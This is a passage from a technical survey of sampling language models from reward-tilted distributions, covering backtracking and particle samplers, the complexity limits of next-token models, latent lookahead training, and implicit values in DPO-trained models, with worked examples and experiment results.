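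Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC can extend all its particles at once, so with enough processors its running time grows linearly with $H$, whereas VGB has to take its steps one after another. But the number of particles in their bound grows as $H^2$, so the bound on total work is of order $H^3$. They also show that a particle method can reproduce VGB's behaviour, so the two repairs are related. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats VGB as a special case of a general process that can continue or rewind.

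The assumption that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth is demanding. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the case where the ratio of the estimate to the true value, and its inverse, are close to 1 on average over prefixes of the tilted distribution. This guarantee does not require an exact final reward, but the number of steps grows as $H^5$. It is also loose. At 100 tokens, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it ensures that 90% of the target's probability lies on texts that VGB samples with at least about 1/58,000 of their target probability. This is still far better than an exponential factor, and Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise these numbers.

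Ordinary training does not ensure even this weaker condition. An estimate fitted by regression can be accurate on average over the base model's texts but useless on the rare prefixes that account for most of the tilted distribution. A small absolute error is not enough either. Suppose that exactly one string of 100 bits qualifies. An estimate of zero for every prefix of up to 50 bits is off by at most $2^{-50}$, but it gives no guidance for the first half, and a search would need about $10^{15}$ tries to find the right one. If the errors are small relative to $Z$, the average weight at the prompt, a simple fix is to add a small multiple of $Z$ to every estimate, so that no promising prefix has an estimate near zero. This requires knowing roughly how large $Z$ is.

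### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues ran their tests on small problems where the right distribution is known or can be approximated. Their program stops as soon as the walk reaches a finished text, which is faster than the procedure in the proofs but could bias the results.

In one test, the lagging estimate arises from ordinary training. The base model writes blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is 1 if the bits before it contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A text qualifies if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit decides how the block will end, but to predict the ending at that point, a network must learn to tell odd counts from even ones, which is difficult with standard training. One bit later, the network can read the result from the last bit. Partway through training, it has learned to recognise a failed block, but not in time to prevent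 it. A token-by-token sampler then fails at about half of the blocks, so it completes ten blocks only about once in a thousand attempts. VGB erases the failed ending and tries again. It found qualifying texts in less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

In the Dyck-grammar test, a model must produce strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square, and then gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets. The model usually failed to complete it correctly. They trained the value function on 10,000 of the model's completions. They then compared VGB with blockwise best-of-$K$, and with a variant that draws blocks in proportion to their scores, at 25 combinations of block length and number of candidates. No combination beat VGB on both the share of correct completions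 and the number of different correct completions. The largest combination used slightly more base-model queries than VGB.

In another comparison, the samplers could use the true reward at the last token, so they produced only correct strings. After the first few rounds of training, VGB placed the opening brackets in more accurate proportions than token-by-token sampling did, averaged over 12 difficult beginnings. It also took fewer steps than rejection sampling on whole texts.

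The evidence from ordinary code is weaker. The task was to write valid test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list, using Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model. All the outputs compared were valid, so the comparison measured whether they occurred in the right proportions. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-by-token sampling, a difference of about twice its standard error over 20 repetitions. The two methods showed no clear difference in the types of object in the test cases or the share of distinct outputs.

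Even without a trained value function, VGB can also do better than just striking out forbidden tokens. In one test, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". The value estimate after $t$ tokens was $\alpha^{H-t}$ if no "e" had appeared and zero otherwise, where $\alpha$ is the typical chance that the next token is acceptable. The walk tends to go back when most of the base model's preferred continuations contain an "e". With $\alpha=0.7$, 78% of moves go backwards if only 20% of the continuations are acceptable, compared with 44% if 90% are. Across a wide range of $\alpha$, VGB's sentences were more probable under a larger model than those of a sampler that only struck out tokens containing "e", and another language model judged them more coherent.

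### Judging a sampler

A sampler can have a high average reward without being accurate. In the earlier example with tokens A and B at $\beta=0.5$, a sampler that always writes B with a good ending has an average reward of 1, while the exact sampler averages 0.72. But the tilted distribution gives that text a probability of only 0.50, and the sampler's KL-regularised objective is 0.143, compared with 0.489 for the exact sampler.

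Zhao and colleagues judge samplers by how tightly they bound $\log Z$. For a sampler whose text probabilities $q(x)$ are known, let $w(x)=p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/q(x)$. If the sampler is exact, this weight equals $Z$ for every text. Otherwise, averaging its logarithm over the sampler's texts gives the evidence lower bound, which falls short of $\log Z$ by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. Averaging it over exact samples from the target gives a value that is too high:

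$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[\log w(x)]=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q).$$

The sampler that reweighted each token only by the reward already visible began with B 20% of the time instead of 51%. Its weight is 1.639 for texts that begin with A and 6.750 for those that begin with B. The average log weight is 0.777 over the sampler's own texts, below the true $\log Z=0.979$, and 1.212 over texts from the target distribution, above it. The gap of 0.435 between these averages is the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler and the target, and it can be measured without knowing $Z$.

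In SMC, the probability of an output depends on the whole population, so $q(x)$ is not available. But multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of $Z$ that is correct on average, however poor the value estimates are. The logarithm of this estimate is, on average, a lower bound on $\log Z$. Zhao and colleagues construct an upper bound from exact samples of the target, and the sum of the two divergences is at most the gap between the bounds. This check works only where exact samples are available, as in infilling.

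A lower bound alone can be misleading, because if a sampler never finds an important group of texts, the omission produces no low weights. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ has the same weakness. It is only 0.69 for the sampler that always writes one text, while $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$ is infinite because that sampler never writes the others. Reporting both directions reveals samplers that get good rewards by ignoring part of the target.

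When the divergences are too hard to estimate, experimenters can count distinct correct strings or compare particular features of the texts, as in the bracket and Python tests. These checks are partial, because a sampler can produce many different correct strings in the wrong proportions.

A sampler can also give better answers even when it misses the target distribution. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with 32 particles on the MATH500 problems and compared it with the best of 32 independent answers, repeating each method 100 times per problem. SMC was more accurate on most problems. In a controlled test that used one prompt to imitate the distribution produced by another, the quality of the value estimate predicted the sampling error well. On mathematics, the quality of the estimate did not predict accuracy, and estimates further from the correct distributions often went with more correct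 answers. If only the final answer counts, a sampler loses nothing by concentrating on one correct solution, even though the tilted distribution would keep many.

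## How hard the exact value is to compute

Resampling and backtracking make up for errors in the value estimate by generating more text. A better network would make smaller errors, but it might still not compute the exact value. A next-token model might be unable to represent the tilted distribution. It might be able to represent the distribution but need more computation per token than it has. Or training might not find a network with the right probabilities, even if one exists.

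### What a next-token model can represent

In principle, a next-token model can represent the tilted distribution exactly if texts have bounded length. An energy-based model gives every finished text a score $E(x)$ and makes the text's probability proportional to $e^{E(x)}$. The tilted distribution has this form, with $E(x)=\log p_0(x)+r(x)/\beta$. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that energy-based models and next-token models over texts of bounded length correspond one to one, with each pair defining the same distribution.

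To convert an energy-based model, split its score into a part $g(s,a)$ for each token. For the tilted distribution, $g(s,a)$ is $\log p_0(a\mid s)$, and the end token also receives $r(x)/\beta$. A next-token model outputs a number called a logit for each candidate token, then exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities. The right logits are

$$\ell(s,a)=g(s,a)+\log\sum_b e^{\ell(sa,b)},$$

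without the second term when $a$ is the end token. For the tilted distribution the second term is $\log W(sa)$, so this is the recursion for $W$ in another notation. In the example with tokens A and B at $\beta=0.5$, the base model's log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609, and the values add 0.494 and 1.910. The logits are therefore 0.271 and 0.300, which give B its probability of 0.507.

With a vocabulary of $m$ tokens and texts of length $T$, recovering the scores $g$ from the logits along a text takes on the order of $mT$ operations, but computing the logits from the scores takes on the order of $m^T$, which is as infeasible as listing every text.

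Training on texts from the target distribution can avoid this conversion. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of its next-token log-probabilities, so a next-token model that can fit any function minimises its training loss when it matches the distribution of the training texts exactly. If those texts are the accepted drafts from rejection sampling, the model learns to begin with B 51% of the time without anyone computing $W$. Blondel and colleagues argue, against critics who call next-token training short-sighted, that its optimum already accounts for the future and that failures must come from not reaching this optimum. However, their result takes the training texts as given, and when success is rare, rejection sampling needs many drafts to produce each one.

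They also show that if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at any prefix, the divergence between the model's texts and the target is at most $2T\varepsilon$, in either direction. This bound is loose when errors are small. In the earlier red and blue example, the logit for red is too high by $\log1.1\approx0.095$ at each of 1,000 tokens. The bound is 191, but the actual divergence is about 1.1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, gives a tighter bound of $T\varepsilon^2/2$, which is about 4.5 here.

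For any $\varepsilon$, some standard left-to-right transformer has logits within $\varepsilon$ of the correct ones. Blondel and colleagues take this from an existing approximation theorem, which requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary. The theorem does not show whether such a network would be practical to run or possible to train.

The experiments used texts short enough to list in full, either 4,096 sequences of four tokens or 65,536 sequences of eight. The transformers had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters and were trained on the exact average loss over all sequences. The next-token model and the energy-based model had nearly identical loss curves and reached the same minimum. When almost all the probability lay on one sequence, the distributions still converged but the logits did not, because very different logits can all give a token a probability near 1. These results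 confirm the algebra, but at this size a network can nearly memorise the answer for every prefix.

The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect next-token predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The theorem supports the "as if", but Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token model's task is harder. An energy-based network scores the finished text, while a next-token network must compute both the local score and the combined value of every possible future from the prefix alone. Blondel and colleagues leave a formal comparison of the two learning problems to later work.

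### Exact values count solutions

A case from logic shows how hard the second job can be. A Boolean formula combines variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes the whole formula true. Suppose the prompt contains a formula with $n$ variables, the base model writes $n$ random bits as an assignment, and a yes/no reward checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. The base model could hardly be simpler, and the check is fast. After $t$ bits,

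$$W(s)=\frac{\text{number of satisfying completions of }s}{2^{\,n-t}}.$$

The formula $(A_1\lor\lnot A_2\lor A_3)\land(A_1\lor\lnot A_4)$ is satisfied if $A_1$ is true, or if $A_4$ is false and either $A_2$ is false or $A_3$ is true. All eight completions satisfy it when $A_1=1$, and three of eight do when $A_1=0$, so the exact sampler must write 1 first with probability $8/11$.

Anyone with the exact next-token probabilities could use them to count the solutions. Every satisfying assignment is equally likely under the conditional distribution, so each has probability one divided by the number of solutions. For the assignment 1101, the token probabilities $8/11$, $1/2$, $1/2$ and $1/2$ multiply to $1/11$, so the formula has 11 solutions. Nobody knows an efficient method that counts the solutions of every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

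Even rough probabilities can be hard to get. Suppose we take a formula with $N$ solutions and add a new variable at the front. If the new variable is 0, all the others must be 0 too, and if it is 1, the others must satisfy the original formula. The new formula has $N+1$ solutions, $N of which start with 1, so the exact sampler writes 1 first with probability $N/(N+1)$. That is zero if the original formula has no solution and at least one half if it has any. We could therefore use a sampler that got this probability roughly right to decide whether the original formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. In such problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

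### A limit on all compact next-token models

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about this difficulty for language models. It considers strings of bits that encode a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, and gives each string of $n$ bits the weight $(1/3)^{n+1}$. This weight is the string's probability under a base model that, at each step, writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. The paper's distribution is therefore this base model conditioned on a yes/no check that the string encodes a formula and a satisfying assignment, so the theorem applies directly to tilted distributions.

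The theorem allows a model's computation per token and its number of parameters to grow as any polynomial in the length of the string. The parameters can come from unlimited data and training, or even from an oracle. Lin and colleagues prove that no such model has the right next-token probabilities for strings of every length, provided that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. The advice string depends only on the length of the input and grows polynomially with it. A model's parameters serve as the advice. The assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists accept it.

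The limit also applies to approximation: for some distributions, no model of this kind gets all the non-zero next-token probabilities right to within a constant factor, even if it uses random numbers in its computation. Some of these distributions give every string a positive probability, so the result does not depend on telling zero from almost zero. Kim and colleagues prove a related result assuming only that P ≠ NP. For some efficient base model and efficient check, no efficient next-token model has the same set of possible texts as the conditional distribution. Their result does not cover models whose parameters grow with the length of the text.

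These are all worst-case results about what happens as strings get longer. They don't give a length at which any particular model must fail, and a large enough table of stored answers can handle every string up to a fixed length. They also don't show that hard distributions are typical. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most efficiently checkable sets of strings cause the problem.

A stronger assumption gives a distribution that is hard on average. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a number and then its two prime factors, and assumes that no efficient program can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. Under this assumption, any efficient next-token model produces a distribution at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one. The documents are still easy to generate as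 wholes, by picking two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. The difficulty comes entirely from having to choose the product before the factors while matching the correct distribution.

In these cases, the difficulty lies in the reward check, but a complicated base model can also make the exact value hard to compute, even when the property is simple. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the chance that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, one could read this chance from the network's output for the last position. For a real language model, the exact calculation sums over all the texts that could come before the last word. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise points out that exact conditioning on complete sequences can be hard even when next-token evaluation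 is efficient. Ctrl-G, described earlier, avoids both difficulties by pairing a hidden Markov model with a finite automaton.

### Values that are easy to estimate

Many useful properties are much easier to forecast than the solutions of a formula. If the first few words of a reply are in French, the chance that it will finish in French is close to 1. In the red, blue and black example, the value of a prefix without black is $2/3$ raised to the number of tokens remaining. Rohatgi and colleagues note that in some settings an approximate value is tractable even though the exact value is not.

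The temperature has a lot to do with this. For a reward of 1 or 0, one can estimate $W$ by sampling continuations and averaging $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Whatever the chance of success, the number of continuations needed for a relative standard error of $\delta$ is at most

$$\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)^2}{4\,e^{1/\beta}\,\delta^2}.$$

For an error of 10%, this is about 140 continuations at $\beta=0.5$, 550,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 12 billion at $\beta=0.05$.

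Even in the satisfiability example, the value is hard to approximate only when the tilt gives substantial probability to a success that the base model almost never produces and that no shortcut finds. Suppose a formula has 50 variables and one solution. At $\beta=0.5$, $W$ at the prompt is almost exactly 1, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. The solution reaches half of the tilted distribution only when $e^{1/\beta}=2^{50}$, or $\beta\approx0.029$, and sampling would then need more than $10^{15}$ continuations.

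There is limited evidence that ordinary text contains next-token probabilities that are hard to compute. Lin and colleagues trained tilted distributions of the form $p_0(x)\,e^{g(x)}$, where $p_0$ is a next-token model and $g$ is a network, trained on the same data, that scores the whole text. These models predicted encyclopedia articles, reviews and news slightly but significantly better than $p_0$ alone, so the whole-text score captured something that $p_0$ did not. This is only weak evidence of hard-to-compute probabilities, because the gain could also come from the extra network or from imperfect training.

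### More computation before a token

Lin and colleagues compare four families of models by what each gives up. In the table, "compact" means the number of parameters grows at most polynomially with length.

| Family | Compact | Easy to score a text | Easy to sample | Sets of texts it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | yes | yes | yes | some of those with a fast check |
| Energy-based model | yes | yes | no | all of those with a fast check |
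| Next-token model with hidden text | yes | no | yes | also those where the check needs a hint |
| Stored table of answers | no | yes | yes | any |

The third family resembles a model that writes out its reasoning and then shows only the answer. Scoring an answer becomes hard because its probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text adds a great deal of power if it comes before the visible text, but none if it comes after. When the hidden text comes first, a model can write a hidden solution and then a visible problem to fit it, just as one can choose two primes before writing their product.

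A user's prompt removes this advantage, because it fixes the problem before the model starts to reason. Written reasoning then helps by giving the model more steps of computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but it can use its own output as input to the next step. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that enough intermediate steps extend what a transformer can compute. In the satisfiability example, a model could try an assignment, find the clause that fails and try another.

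Reasoning before answering also changes which values the model needs. If the model answers immediately, the first bit of the answer depends on a count of solutions. If it reasons first, its first token only has to begin a line of reasoning that is likely to succeed, and many ways to begin may be about equally good. The solution may already be in the prefix by the time the model writes the answer, in which case finding the value of the next bit takes little more than copying.

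Searching through all assignments still takes too many reasoning tokens as formulas grow. Even if each token could test one assignment, 8,192 tokens would cover only 13 variables, and each additional variable would double the number needed. More generally, if the number of reasoning tokens grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, so does the total computation. Under the same assumption as before, no such model reliably solves every formula.

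The extra computation need not appear as text. Lin and colleagues mention that each step could call a lookahead or reasoning algorithm. Another option is lookahead attention, in which the network uses provisional representations of later tokens to choose the present one. Ordinary left-to-right attention cannot do this because nothing exists yet after the current position.

### Latent lookahead training

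In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) build this kind of attention into training. Their motivating example is a small Sudoku in which the first blank could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later blank can hold only a 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills the blanks in order needs to take the later blank into account before it writes the first digit.

At a chosen position, the model pauses before producing the next token. It feeds its final hidden state, the vector from which it would normally compute the next token's probabilities, back in as an additional input. It repeats this $\tau$ times, producing a chain of latent tokens that never appear in the text. The model is trained to predict the next real token from the first latent token, the one after it from the second, and so on. The latent tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the model can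 use a provisional guess about a late digit to revise its guess about the first. It then chooses the next visible token using the first latent position.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on Sudoku, mazes and a graph problem called ProsQA, with one round of lookahead before the answer. They used enough latent tokens to cover the whole Sudoku solution or the whole ProsQA chain of reasoning. The pause-token baseline has the same number of extra positions but makes a prediction only at the last one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

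| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The large gain is on full-size Sudoku, where pause tokens didn't help. The maze result is inconclusive because the difference between 18.5% and 21.5% is only six of the 200 test mazes.

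Further comparisons help show whether the ordinary model lacked computation or suitable training. Making it deeper hardly helped on the small Sudoku, raising accuracy from 78% with two layers to 80% with 32. Latent lookahead with 15 passes through two layers reached 89% using roughly as much computation as the 32-layer model. A version with the same repeated passes but supervision only at the last latent token did better than ordinary training but worse than the full method, so both the additional passes and the training signal from future tokens contributed. Accuracy also fell when the latent tokens could attend only left to right, as one would expect if later guesses help to correct earlier ones.

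These tasks have no separate reward, but Sudoku is close to the yes/no case. If a puzzle has one solution, a digit has a non-zero value only if it belongs to that solution, so it is enough that the latent tokens learn to predict the single correct continuation. When many endings are possible, the exact rule needs their combined weight, and these experiments do not test whether the method can learn that weight.

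The gains mostly disappeared when Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to existing language models by fine-tuning. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from 38.0% accuracy on school arithmetic to 39.0% with four latent tokens and 37.9% with six. On algebra word problems, it went from 24.0% to 23.0% with four and 26.8% with six. The half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gained at most 0.7 points on arithmetic and nothing on Sudoku. Each fine-tuned model had only one training run, so differences this small are weak evidence of any effect.

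Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, so the method has less to add. That does not fit the Sudoku result well, since Qwen solved at most about 11% of the puzzles with or without latent tokens. Their other explanation, that a model already trained on next-token prediction has trouble learning to use the latent tokens, seems more likely there. Training from scratch also takes more computation, because the model must produce the latent tokens one after another. Special attention rules let it process several lookahead positions in parallel, but the number of passes per training step still grows with $\tau$.

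## Reading a value out of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or preference pairs can build the tilt into the model's weights. The resulting model can be sampled like any other language model, without a separate prefix scorer. If it matches the tilted distribution exactly, we can still recover much of the value function by comparing its probabilities with the base model's.

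### The log-ratio identity

The exact next-token rule multiplies the base probability of a token by $e^{(V(sa)-V(s))/\beta}$. Dividing both sides by the base probability and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p^*(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}=\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the token's log ratio. In the A/B example at $\beta=0.5$, the first token is B with probability 0.5073 under the tuned model and 0.2 under the base model, so the log ratio is $\ln(0.5073/0.2)=0.931$. The exponentiated values give the same number, $\ln 6.750-\ln 2.661=0.931$.

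When we add the log ratios along a text, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With $s_0$ for the bare prompt, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_t\log\frac{p^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\frac{r(x)-V(s_0)}{\beta}.$$

The sum up to an unfinished prefix $s$ is $(V(s)-V(s_0))/\beta$. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for prefixes of every length.

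| Text | Log ratio, first token | Log ratio, ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | −0.485 | 1.506 | 1.021 |
| A, bad ending | −0.485 | −0.494 | −0.979 |
| B, good ending | 0.931 | 0.090 | 1.021 |
| B, bad ending | 0.931 | −1.910 | −0.979 |

The two good texts have the same total log ratio because they have the same reward, but the total is split differently between their tokens. A good ending was already likely after B, so most of the total comes from B. A good ending was unlikely after A, so the ending has a large positive log ratio and the choice of A has a negative one. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this division of a final reward among earlier choices credit assignment.

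### What the log ratios determine

Log ratios determine differences between values but not their absolute level. Adding 5 to every reward raises every soft value by 5 but leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so comparing the two models cannot reveal the change. One finished text with a known reward fixes the level for its prompt. In the example, a good ending has a reward of 1 and a total log ratio of 1.021, so the value at the prompt is $1-0.5\times1.021=0.489$, and every other value for that prompt follows. The calculation also requires $\beta$, because the log ratios give only value differences divided by $\beta$.

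The level differs from prompt to prompt, so total log ratios from different prompts are not comparable. With a yes/no property, every qualifying text has a total log ratio of $-\log Z$. This is 0.1 on a prompt where 90% of the base model's texts qualify and 4.6 on a prompt where 1% do, although a qualifying text is equally successful on either prompt.

The tuned model's probabilities alone don't determine even the differences between soft values. In the example, it begins with A 49% of the time and B 51%, although their soft values are 0.25 and 0.95. The other model in the ratio must be the one used to measure divergence during training. This is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on sample responses, rather than the original pretrained one.

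Any two models $q$ and $p_0$ that give positive probability to the same texts have a log ratio, however the models were produced. If we define the reward of a text as $\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}$, then $Z=1$ and $q$ is exactly the tilted distribution for this reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that, when rewards are assigned to individual tokens, every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. (A Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a given situation, which here means adding a token to a prefix.) The paper adds that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

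The existence of a log ratio is therefore not evidence that the network computes a value. Suppose a programmer adds 1.416 to the base model's logit for B at the first token of every response. At the original prompt, this gives exactly the right first-token probabilities. At the second prompt, where good endings usually follow A, it still gives B a probability of 0.507, but the exact rule gives 0.057. Log ratios that change correctly from one prompt to the next are better evidence of lookahead. Determining whether the network represents anything like a value internally requires experiments on its activations.

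### Models trained on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the identity to train a model without a separate reward model. It takes the Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred response $x_w$ and a rejected response $x_l$, and replaces each reward with $\beta$ times the total log ratio:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(x_w)}{p_0(x_w)}-\beta\log\frac{q(x_l)}{p_0(x_l)}\right).$$

At the optimum, each term is the response's reward minus $V(s_0)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels.

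DPO's derivation treats the response as a single choice, but Rafailov and colleagues rederive it token by token. If each token can have its own reward $r(s,a)$, then at the optimum

$$\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(sa)-V(s).$$

When the reward comes only at the end, the right side for any token before the last is the change in value. Preferences between whole responses cannot distinguish this change from an immediate reward, because both give a response the same total, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Researchers therefore often call the left side the token's implicit reward.

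The loss contains only totals for complete responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that the preference model behind it does not cover partial responses. Rashid and colleagues made a similar objection to reward models, whose scores for prefixes can be arbitrary. A language model is more constrained, because its next-token probabilities must add up to one at every prefix. So if the totals are right for every possible response, they can be divided among the tokens in only one way.

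But real preference data cover very few of the possible texts. Suppose every pair in the A/B example compares a good ending with a bad one after the same first token. The first token's log ratio then cancels from every comparison. Training could fit the data perfectly and correct the endings while leaving B's probability at 20%. The log ratios would imply that A and B are equally promising.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to management, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The rewards of the changed words stood out, while those of the other tokens barely moved.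 This is the pattern one would hope for, but it comes from inspecting examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

They also use the identity to interpret search. Maximising reward plus $\beta\log p_0(x)$ is the same as finding the text with the highest probability under the optimal tuned model, because the intermediate values cancel. They tested this on 256 prompts, using GPT-4 to compare the DPO models' summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. A beam search that kept five partial summaries raised the models' win rates by 10–15%, but with more beams the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. The gain is only weak evidence about implied values, because searching for likely text can help even when the model's probabilities do not encode the right values.

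Log ratios can also steer a different model. One method that Rafailov and colleagues discuss multiplies a new base model's token probabilities by a power of the ratio between a tuned model and its own reference. The tuned model and its reference together score each prefix, but these values are only approximate for the new model because they are based on continuations by the original reference model.

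Another use is to select training data. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) trains a DPO model on a moderate amount of data and uses it to score every token in the target preference dataset. It then uses these scores to select the important tokens and trains the final model only on those. The method assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards.

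A good response can have a negative implicit reward. Averaged over the base model's own texts, the total log ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,q)$, which is negative whenever the models differ (−0.46 in the A/B example). Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before applying DPO, so those responses are typical of the base model. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why even preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. The implicit reward is therefore informative only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

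### Whether implied values predict outcomes

If partial sums of log ratios approximate the value, they should help identify promising beginnings. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models based on Llama 3 8B. It generates 128 beginnings and scores each by the log ratios between a DPO-trained model and its reference. It keeps the best 32, generates four continuations of each, and repeats until the responses are four segments long. An ordinary reward model then chooses among the finished responses.

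They compared this with best-of-128, which generates the same number of tokens and uses the same reward model for its final choice. GPT-4 judged the results on 100 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with three random seeds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tree search when responses were limited to 384 tokens. The uncertainty is between two and three percentage points.

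| Score for unfinished responses | Win rate against best-of-128 |
|---|---|
| Sum of log ratios | 61.5% |
| Sum weighted towards early tokens | 62.1% |
| Sum with exponentially decaying weights | 57.0% |
| Average log ratio per token | 59.1% |
| Tuned model's log-probability alone | 21.7% |
| The same, averaged per token | 22.0% |

Of the scores in the table, only the plain sum equals a difference in value under the identity. Qiu and colleagues recommend the version weighted towards early tokens, but its lead over the plain sum is well within the uncertainty. The last two rows confirm that the base model is necessary. Without it, the score favours text that was likely anyway, and pruning does far more harm than good.

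The source of the scores also mattered. When the reward model scored the unfinished responses, the tree search did only very slightly better than best-of-128. In a separate comparison with about an eighth of the computation, log-ratio pruning won 63.2% of the time at 192 tokens and 55.2% at 384. Two earlier methods that use a reward model to stop or reject unfinished responses won between 48.8% and 51.0%.

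The log ratios were less reliable on finished responses. Qiu and colleagues also ran best-of-128 using the total log ratio, instead of the reward model, to make the final choice. This did better at 192 tokens but much worse at 384. Finished responses should be the easiest case, since their value is their reward. The DPO model had also learned from preferences generated by the same reward model, so at the optimum the two should have ranked the responses in the same order. The poor results on longer responses suggest that the DPO model was well short of the optimum, although its log ratios were still accurate enough to prune with. However, Rafailov and colleagues cite the strong performance of DPO models as classifiers of finished responses on the reasoning tasks in RewardBench, a test of reward models.

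On school arithmetic, pruning by log ratios helped mainly when the token limit was tight. When a model that scores individual reasoning steps made the final choice among 128 candidates, the tree search solved 51.0% of problems within 192 tokens, compared with 43.7% for best-of-128. Within 384 tokens, the tree search solved 95.7% and best-of-128 solved 97.3%, a difference within the uncertainty. All these experiments test whether the scores are useful for choosing responses, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the final reward accurately.

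Choi and colleagues train the log ratios of prefixes directly. Their method draws several complete responses to a prompt and cuts them all at the same random length. It then adjusts the model so that, across the group, each prefix's ratio $q(s)/p_0(s)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ for its finished response. $Z$ is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. They prove that with unlimited data and capacity this recovers the soft value, up to a constant that depends on the prompt and length. For math problems, they cut between reasoning steps instead of tokens, so the method scores each step without needing step labels.

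Training on prefixes gave higher rewards than a simpler version that matches only complete responses in five of six combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average reward for assistant responses rose from 2.56 to 3.37, while the reward for summaries was almost unchanged, at 3.40 and 3.35. These figures come from the best of three training runs. They support using implied values as a training signal, but they do not measure how close those values came to the true ones.

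### Errors at individual tokens

The identity holds for an exact fit, which real training does not guarantee. Zhang measures the error at each token with a residual, the difference between the two sides of the identity:

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}-\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}=\log\frac{p^*(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}.$$

A positive residual means that the tuned model gives the token too little probability. Added along a text, the residuals give

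$$\sum_t\epsilon(x_{<t},x_t)=\frac{r(x)-V(s_0)}{\beta}-\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Training can minimise the squared totals, which requires only the reward and the value at the prompt, or the squared individual residuals, which requires the value at every prefix. Zhang proves that both losses are zero only at the tilted distribution, if the data cover every possible text and the network can represent the target.

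With less data, errors within a text can cancel. Suppose a tuned model begins with B 55% of the time and follows it with a good ending 90.9% of the time. The text "B, good ending" then has the correct probability, 0.50, and a total residual of zero, so checking only this text's probability would reveal no error. But the residuals of its two tokens are −0.081 and +0.081. The log ratio of B overstates its value, and the model writes "B, bad ending" nearly seven times too often.

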